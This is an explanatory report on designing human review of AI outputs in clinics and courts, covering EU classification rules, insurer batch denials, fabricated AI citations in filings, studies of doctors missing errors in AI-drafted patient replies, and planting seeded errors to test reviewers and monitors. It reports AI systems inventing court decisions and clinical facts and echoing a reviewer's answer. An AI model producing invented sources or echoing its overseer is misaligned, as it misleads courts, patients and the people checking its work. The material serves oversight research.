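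The draft also has a test of substance. AI may "improve" work that a person has finished without making the system high-risk, but only if its changes do not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. Software that tidied the doctor's housing letter would pass this test unless it changed "difficult" to "cannot".

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still a draft, on 19 May 2026. The Guidelines give 23 July as the end of the consultation, a month later than Bauer's date. The Commission acknowledges that even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

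### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures it covered for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

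The doctors had the formal authority to decide otherwise, and their action triggered each denial. But 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file or form a view of it. The reporters also found that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so it could not rely on appeals to expose its mistakes.

Cigna replied that the press had mischaracterised PXDX. The company described the system as simple sorting software, not AI, that sped up payment for routine claims. It also said the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

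The point about treatment is fair, but the patient could still receive the bill. Cigna may well be right that PXDX wasn't AI, but this doesn't help its case, because a doctor can sign without exercising judgement whether the software is a language model or a lookup table. A better defence is that if an insurer never pays for a particular test with a particular diagnosis, a doctor may add nothing by reading each file. In that case the insurer should call the result an automated denial, and it can't use the doctor's signature to satisfy a law that requires her medical judgement.

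### Court filings with invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers researched the case with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. That lawyer wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed the filing, but didn't read the decisions it cited. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the citations after the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions.

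The case became famous, but eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier about a self-represented plaintiff.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, mostly citations. The list had 149 cases in early June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill, 2026). The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day afterwards.

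These figures don't give a failure rate for lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI and the list leaves out inventions that no court noticed. It also includes people without lawyers, whose filings had no professional reviewer. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that most of this year's errors came from such people, often in employment tribunals. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, although eDiscovery Today objects that better detection should also have turned up more cases from earlier years.

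The professional cases are striking because the error is easy to catch. A lawyer can check that a decision exists by searching a legal database, which takes very little legal judgement. A lawyer who signs without doing this has probably also skipped the harder check of whether the decision supports the argument.

Some recent penalties are much heavier than the one in *Mata*. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and the lawyer was fined and referred to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

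A milder case from Delaware, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, is more useful to a designer. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. A company that gives its reviewer a finished document just before the deadline likewise makes her responsible for contents she hasn't had time to judge.

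England has had similar failures. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October. In one recent case, a senior Crown prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist, which the Guardian understands came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A firm that requires review only when staff report using AI could miss an error like this, because the person searching may not think of a search as using AI.

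Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which a police officer uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim statement that would move a judge to tears and secure the highest sentence. The officer's judgement shaped the statement, but that does not make it co-creation, because a victim's statement is supposed to express the victim's own account and this one's wording came from the software and the officer. A designer applying the five questions has to ask them about the person whose account the output is supposed to express, in this case the victim.

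Some courts now ask for more than a signature. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This specifies what the lawyer has to check, which a general signature doesn't. A hurried lawyer can still sign the verification without reading it, but that will be harder to excuse afterwards.

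### Does joint work give better results?

A person can form a real view, change the substance of the output and still make it worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual starting point on this, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

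On average, the pairs did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23).

Much depended on who was better alone. When people were, the pairs beat both partners (g = 0.46). When the AI was, the pairs did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for different tasks and got both results:

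| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. This matters for human review because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

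The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed an average loss in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and an average gain in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). But only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The evidence that pairs do better in creation tasks than in decision tasks is stronger than the evidence that they gain anything in creation tasks.

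Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pairs compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pairs compared with the better partner | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
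| Effect sizes behind the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The pattern held when the technology changed. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so the figures don't show that pairing has become worse. The new analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, 420 in all, and these take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those on sale now. If stronger models outperform people working alone at more tasks, the earlier results suggest that human review will lower average quality in more cases. A clinic would then need another reason to keep a doctor in the process, such as her ability to stop rare, disastrous errors or the patient's right to a human decision.

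Dividing the work between a person and an AI looks more promising than having the person judge a finished answer. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better relative to the stronger partner working alone when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. At the clinic, dividing the work might mean that the doctor examines the patient and chooses the dose while the AI explains the side effects in plain language.

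The 2024 result is weak evidence that using AI is safe for drafting but dangerous for deciding. The number of effect sizes is small, and the 2026 analysis gives little support for that conclusion. Its text reports that people and AI performed about equally well alone on creation tasks, but it reports no gain from pairing them on those tasks.

High-risk drafts also usually contain decisions. The reply to the dizzy patient is a piece of writing, but it includes a choice among a few options about whether he should keep taking his tablets. An experiment that scored the reply for overall quality could rate it highly for clarity and tone even though the dose was wrong. Averages also hide rare errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves suggest that including people in high-stakes work may be worthwhile if they reduce the number of very serious mistakes.

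The experiments measured people who were asked to work on the task, so they are weak evidence about a doctor who sends AI drafts unedited because forty more are waiting. If she doesn't read the drafts, what she sends her patients has the same error rate as the AI working alone.

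## Building a review step that catches errors

Even a doctor who reads the drafts can miss most of the mistakes in them. Biro and colleagues tested this on the same kind of work as the clinic's in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025).

They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, reviewing and editing an AI-drafted reply to each. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

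- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, down to a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

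Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine, sent the drafts containing errors without editing them. At least 13 doctors missed each error, so at least four each time must have edited the draft and left the mistake in.

Missing two thirds means a detection rate of one third, the figure used earlier in the clinic's calculation. That figure is rough, because with only 20 doctors, a miss rate of 65% on one error is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Doctors in a real clinic might do better, because they know their patients and a mistake would hurt somebody. They might also do worse, because it is harder to stay alert for rare errors, and only 2% of the clinic's drafts are assumed to be wrong, compared with more than a fifth of the simulated ones. Every doctor worked from drafts, so there is no way to tell how many would have missed the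 ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

### How a careful reader misses a mistake

Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem with the child's reply, although Medical Economics describes the signs as textbook. Several factors probably kept the other 15 from flagging it.

A doctor who sees a reply about stomach viruses beside the parent's message tends to look for signs that fit the reply, which psychologists call anchoring.

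*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how strongly AI suggestions can influence radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, next to ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

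A doctor checking a trainee's letter may take clumsy wording as a sign of hurried thinking, but she rarely gets that warning from an AI draft because it usually reads well. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The advice about stomach viruses may have been good, but the doctor had to think of diabetes herself to see what was missing. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored AI advice on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share may be a little high, since their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the AI had implied it without stating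 it.

Most of the drafts the doctors read had no errors, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the doctors less attentive. At the clinic's assumed error rate, a doctor would read 49 correct drafts for every one with an error.

Reviewers working through an inbox also have an incentive to approve drafts, because approving one is quicker than correcting it. Some of the drafts they review are unnecessary. In the New York health system studied in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered.

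Loss of skill takes longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to take over when the machine fails. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, so a reliable machine leaves them badly prepared to take over. Gaube and colleagues count Bainbridge's paper among decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industry that bears on the oversight of AI. A doctor who has edited drafts for five years may be slower to think of ketoacidosis than one who has written her own replies, but an experiment lasting an hour or two can't show whether this happens.

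### How much of this is the AI's fault?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

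That gap is an average over all six cases. If wrong advice did damage only in the three altered cases, it lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points in each. But the other group received unaltered advice, which probably raised its scores, so part of the gap reflects help the first group didn't get. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice, though it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

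*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares AI-assisted diagnoses with unassisted ones. The software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and in 93 of these the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so these matches are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear. The other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help, while 32 became less accurate.

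So people and software sometimes get the same case wrong because it is hard. But the result may make review in the clinic look more reliable than it is. A pathologist presumably looks at the slide whatever the software predicts, while a doctor given a finished reply can skip the patient's record.

Human review has clearly worked in at least one case. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than one third, probably because the person who dictated a note already knows what it should say. A doctor who dictated "no chest pain" and reads "chest pain" can compare the note with what she remembers saying. When she reads an AI reply to the dizzy patient, she has nothing to compare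 it with unless she has already formed her own opinion.

Professionals working alone also produce incomplete work. O'Kane and colleagues report that nurses' written records omitted 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. In direct comparisons, AI notes left out less than clinicians' notes did but contained more invented information. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American generalist doctors, who wrote better treatment plans with AI than with conventional resources. However, the doctors left out many of the AI's good suggestions and scored below many AI systems working alone. The clinic should therefore compare reviewed drafts with the replies its doctors would write unaided at the end of a long day, rather than with perfect replies.

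### What doctors do with drafts at work

In real inboxes, staff ignore most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some from live systems. Staff used 12% of the drafts in one system and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that also included nurses, but staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The 75 professionals in the New York study used 19.4%.

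*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports low use and a near-universal need for editing. The two reviews share four authors and probably many of the same studies, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

These figures count against the idea that doctors approve whatever the AI drafts, but they don't contradict the simulation. At work, a doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write her own reply, so the drafts she uses are the ones that looked good to her, which would include drafts with plausible errors.

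Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI-drafted replies often missed the clinical context. Sarah Preum of Dartmouth says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Her team is trying to fix this by training models on a mix of doctors' and AI replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

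Low use in these pilots is a poor guide for the clinic because most of the live systems ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. As drafts improve, doctors will probably use more of them and read each one less closely.

The live studies mostly measured how many drafts were used, how much they were edited and how long the work took. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In another, doctors saved no time but reported less exhaustion, which may be enough reason for a clinic to keep the software. To learn how many wrong drafts got through, somebody would have to reread the replies that patients received. Reviewers do have serious errors to catch, at least with older models. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

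Reviewers also differ greatly in how often they correct AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that, among 141 British GPs who use AI to write up consultations, 41% said they correct nearly all of the notes and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The GPs who make few corrections may have better software, or they may be reading less. A survey can't distinguish the two, because GPs can report only the errors they noticed.

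### Judging first, showing sources and adding a second AI

Having a doctor commit to an answer before she sees the AI's draft might keep the draft from anchoring her. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%.

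The trial was too small to detect a three-point gap between the two orders. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's output first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. Anyone who recommends that doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's output needs to address this result.

However, it doesn't show which order catches more errors. The AI alone scored 87%, about as well as the doctors who used it, so relying on it usually helped. The clinic needs to know what happens in the few cases where the AI is wrong, and a trial would have to compare the two orders on those cases.

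Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases where the AI received the doctor's answer before giving its own, its analysis included all three of her initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the AI write its draft without seeing the doctor's view.

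Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's only partly protects them from adopting its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

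Fifteen of the 17 reversals happened when the doctor thought that at least one source supported the AI. This is awkward for designers, because showing sources beside claims is meant to help reviewers check them. It did help when the AI was right:

| | Doctor saw support in the sources | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
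| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept her own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The bottom row is based on few cases. The doctors themselves rated the sources, so those the AI had already persuaded may have rated them generously. Nobody saw the AI's answers without sources, so the study can't show whether hiding the sources would be safer.

On balance, the clinic should show sources, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support in at least one source, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But the source should be the patient's own record wherever possible, with the relevant line quoted next to the claim. Even when a guideline is genuine and the AI reports it accurately, it may not suit a particular patient, such as a man who fell last winter.

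The format of the AI's explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several. Radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

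A second AI system can check the first one's work before the doctor sees it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors got the note and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them worked.

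Wu and colleagues tested AI checkers without a doctor involved. A second model improved the advice only if the final reviewer was strong. Teams that combined models from different companies also did better than a model reviewing its own work, probably because those models make partly different mistakes.

A traffic light would be less useful in the clinic than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the clinic's checker flags 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong. The checker flags 16 of them, along with 98 sound drafts, so only about one warning in seven is real, and the doctor will soon learn to click past them. The other four wrong drafts get a green light, which invites her to read them less carefully than she would with no light. It would be better for the checker to list what appears to be missing, which the doctor can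 verify in seconds, and to display nothing when it finds no problem.

### Reasons, workload and a second reader

None of the trials above varied the reasons reviewers had to give, the number of drafts they handled or the number of people who read each draft. The case for changing these depends on how people are likely to respond.

Many review screens require an explanation only when the reviewer rejects the output, which makes agreeing easier than rejecting. The clinic can correct this by asking for a short reason either way. The reason should include a fact, such as the patient's latest blood pressure, because a doctor can type "agree" without looking at anything. Some doctors will paste the same sentence every time, but the repetition will be visible in the log.

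Every other measure takes time, and a cap on workload protects that time. Gaube and colleagues list the time available for review among the conditions an organisation must set, along with clear responsibilities. If the clinic allows two minutes per clinical reply, it can give a doctor 30 an hour, and it must decide in advance what happens to the thirty-first. Without a colleague to take the overflow, a cap only makes patients wait longer. The clinic can reduce the load without making anyone worse off by not drafting replies to messages that don't need one.

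A second reader helps to the extent that she makes different mistakes from the first. If each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch about 56%. On the clinic's earlier figures, the second reading would prevent another $13 of harm per reply and cost $4.

But the two readings won't be fully independent. An error that 15 out of 20 doctors miss is hard to spot, and a second doctor who reads the same draft will probably miss it for the same reason. She may also read less carefully if she can see that a colleague has signed it. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a clinic that copies this should hide the first doctor's verdict from the second. Double reading makes most sense for replies that could do the gravest harm. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which an operator monitors individual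 outputs and an expert reviews the borderline cases.

Checklists for critical details are also only a recommendation so far. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that reviewers of AI-written notes check medicines, doses, allergies, side of the body (left or right), negations and follow-up, and that reviewers of patient messages check urgency and warning symptoms. It reports that none of the evidence it examined evaluated how these measures affect harm. Checklists take little effort, and a separate line for medicines might expose errors like the typo in a medicine's name that most doctors missed.

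### A new review screen for the clinic

The clinic's old screen showed the patient's message, the finished draft and a "send" button. The new one shows things in a different order.

| Stage | What the doctor sees and does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | The message beside the record itself: medicines, doses, recent readings, past falls. No draft yet. | Reasoning |
| 2. Her answer | She chooses "continue", "change" or "stop" and adds a few words. | Trials, with mixed results |
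| 3. The draft | It appears, written without access to her answer. The screen highlights any conflict between the two. | Reasoning, plus Everett and colleagues' finding that the AI echoes doctors |
| 4. Sources | Each claim about the patient has the matching line of the record next to it. Claims without one stand out. | One study, with benefits and a serious risk |
| 5. Critical details | Medicines, doses, allergies, follow-up and warning signs appear in a separate list. | Advice |
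| 6. Omissions | A model from another company names up to three things the draft leaves out. There is no green light. | One trial of a different kind of cue, and benchmark tests |
| 7. Decision | She sends, edits or hands over the reply, and names the fact that decided it. | Reasoning |

The doctor reads the dizzy patient's message and sees his low blood pressure reading and his fall last winter. She chooses "change" and types "halve the dose, recheck in a week". The screen then shows the draft, which tells him to stop the tablets, and highlights the conflict. The second model flags that the draft doesn't tell him what to do if he faints. She corrects the dose, adds a line about fainting, and gives the low reading as her reason. The old screen would have shown her a polite, well-written message telling him to stop the tablets.

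No reply goes out unless the reviewer acts, and the screen doesn't show how many drafts she has cleared. If she can't decide, she can pass the message to a colleague as easily as she can approve it. One clinical message in ten arrives without a draft, so that she keeps writing replies herself. Simpler messages, such as questions about travel vaccines, don't justify all seven stages and skip most of them.

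These steps make review slower. If a clinical reply takes four minutes to review instead of two, the cost of review rises from $4 to $8. On the clinic's figures, the extra time pays for itself if the doctor catches 40% of errors instead of a third, provided she doesn't spoil more of the correct drafts. That is a modest improvement, and the clinic can check for it by putting seeded errors into the queue.

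## Measuring the review and deciding when it can stop

The number of drafts the doctors approve is close to useless for judging whether the new review screen works, though a manager will probably look at it first because the clinic's software already counts it. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the doctor never stops a correct one, the doctor approves 970 drafts after catching every error and 1,000 after catching none.

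| Share of errors the doctor catches | Wrong drafts stopped | Approval rate | Wrong drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| A third | 10 | 99.0% | 20 |
| 90% | 27 | 97.3% | 3 |

A doctor who catches a third of the errors lets through almost seven times as many as one who catches 90%, yet their approval rates differ by less than two percentage points. The approval rate is even harder to interpret because doctors also reject some correct drafts. A doctor who catches a third of the errors and rejects 17 correct drafts approves 97.3% of drafts, the same share as one who catches 90% and rejects no correct drafts.

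Doctors' impressions don't help much either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47% of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. A doctor who read ten such summaries a day would see one with invented material about once every seven working days. If she missed most of these errors, she would sincerely report that the software rarely makes things up.

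### Planting errors on purpose

To test the review with a seeded error, someone changes "halve the dose" to "double the dose" in a sound reply, puts the reply in the queue and records what the doctor does.

If the doctors stop 20 of 60 seeded errors, their estimated detection rate for such errors is 33%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 46%. At one seeded error per fifty drafts, the clinic needs 3,000 drafts to get even this rough estimate, or about 100 hours of review at two minutes per draft.

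Sixty seeded errors are enough to reveal a large improvement, such as a rise in detection from 33% to 60%. But the clinic's new screen is worth the extra time even if it raises detection from 33% to just 40%. To have a good chance of confirming a change that small, the clinic would need about 800 seeded errors on each screen, more than a single clinic can realistically manage. It could pool results with other clinics that use the same software, or ask the provider to run the test.

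Seeded errors can also differ in kind from real ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

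Human reviewers may also be worse at catching omissions than wrong doses, and a wrong dose is easier to plant than a convincing omission. Imagine that the doctors catch half of all wrong doses but only a tenth of omissions, and that 80% of the AI's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong doses. Their true detection rate is 18%, but a test with those proportions reversed would measure it as 42%. The clinic should therefore copy its seeded errors from mistakes the AI has actually made, in roughly the same proportions.

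People may also read differently when they expect mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts with planted wrong figures, and the reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. That experiment isn't direct evidence about doctors, but they could easily respond the same way. If 2% of drafts are wrong, seeding one error per fifty drafts roughly doubles the number of mistakes a doctor meets. This may make her more careful, which is good for patients but makes a one-week test a poor guide to the rest of the year. Seeding at a low, steady rate all year is better because the test conditions are then also the normal ones.

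A clinic that plants errors only in the doctor's queue will overlook failures earlier in the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI agents working inside AI companies, proposes planting flaws anywhere in the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Less than 0.01% of that activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so a test limited to what people see would leave out almost all of it. At the clinic, if the software files a planted message about chest pain under appointment questions, that counts as a miss even though no doctor saw the message.

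A doctor can catch every seeded error by rejecting every draft, so the clinic also has to check a sample of her rejections and edits to see how often she rejected a sound reply or made it worse.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

If the doctors detect one third of the seeded errors, they will approve the other two thirds, so the clinic must make sure that approving a seeded error has no effect.

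- **No real recipient.** Each seeded draft answers an invented patient, or a disguised copy of a message that the clinic dealt with months ago. The account has no working phone number, address or pharmacy.
- **A block at the point of sending.** The software compares every outgoing reply with the list of seeded drafts and refuses to send a match. If it can't reach the list, it sends nothing. The clinic tests the block with a harmless mistake, such as wrong opening hours, before it plants a wrong dose.
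- **Immediate disclosure.** The screen tells the doctor as soon as she has decided, so that she doesn't ring a pharmacy about a patient who doesn't exist. Airport security does the same with X-ray machines that add pictures of weapons to images of real bags.
- **A daily count.** Someone other than the reviewers checks that every seeded draft is accounted for and that none has entered a medical record or the data used to train the AI.

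Doctors should know that the clinic plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. Managers should also avoid ranking individual doctors by how many they catch. If six doctors share 60 planted errors, each sees ten, and the difference between catching three and catching five could easily be luck.

### Measures that use the AI's real mistakes

The clinic can also ask a senior doctor to re-read a random sample of approved drafts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends something similar for research output written by AI, with companies reporting, by severity, the share of outputs with defects and how long each defect took to find.

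Re-reading approved drafts lets the clinic estimate what share of real errors a doctor catches. The doctor who stopped 10 wrong drafts approved 990 others. If the expert re-reads 200 of those and finds four errors, there are probably about 20 among all 990. The doctor has then caught 10 out of 30, or a third. But this works only if the expert is much better at finding errors than the doctor. If she also catches only a third, she will find one or two of the four errors in her sample, and the clinic will estimate the doctor's detection rate at about 60%. She therefore needs the full record and more time, and she should write down her own answer before she reads the approved one.

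Time per draft is the easiest measure to collect, but it can only reveal bad reviews. Two seconds is too short to read a clinical reply, but four minutes may mean careful reading or a phone call. A more useful measure is whether the doctor opened the parts of the record relevant to the answer. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer missed errors because it hadn't looked up the relevant line, and it caught every error on the lines it did look up. People sometimes overlook a mistake right in front of them, so a doctor needs to open the record but may still miss an error after doing so.

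The share of drafts that doctors change in substance may rise because the doctors are reading more carefully, because the drafts have got worse, or because a new doctor has strong views about a particular treatment, such as statins. Someone has to read the edits to find out which.

A reviewer can have a high detection rate and still prevent little of the harm. Suppose that 27 of the 30 wrong drafts contain small mistakes that cost a patient $20 each, and the other three miss an emergency, at a cost of $50,000 each. A doctor who catches only the 27 small mistakes has a detection rate of 90% but has prevented less than 1% of the harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and weighting each miss by its harm comes closest to this. But the weights are guesses, and a single grave case can greatly change the total, so the clinic should also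 read its worst misses one by one.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Organisations usually reduce review in steps. They first review every output before release, then release outputs immediately and check a sample, and may finally stop checking. They tend to justify each step by saying that reviewers have checked many cases and found nothing wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of cases and on how good the reviewers are at finding errors.

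If the AI makes an error in a share p of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

After n cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A run of 250 clean cases therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

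The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the clean run limits d·p, the rate of errors they notice, and the limit on the true error rate p becomes 3/(n·d).

| Clean cases | Highest likely error rate if reviewers catch everything | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 750 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

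The detection rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 23%, the bottom of the interval above, 250 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as about 5%.

On the clinic's earlier figures, prior review of clinical replies is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.4%. To show that the rate is that low, the clinic needs 750 cases with no errors found if its reviewers catch every error, or 2,250 if they catch a third. It needs that many for each group of patients and each type of message that might differ, because 2,250 error-free replies about blood pressure don't establish the error rate for replies about insulin. The clinic should also set the target before it looks at the results, so that it isn't tempted to stop counting when they look good.

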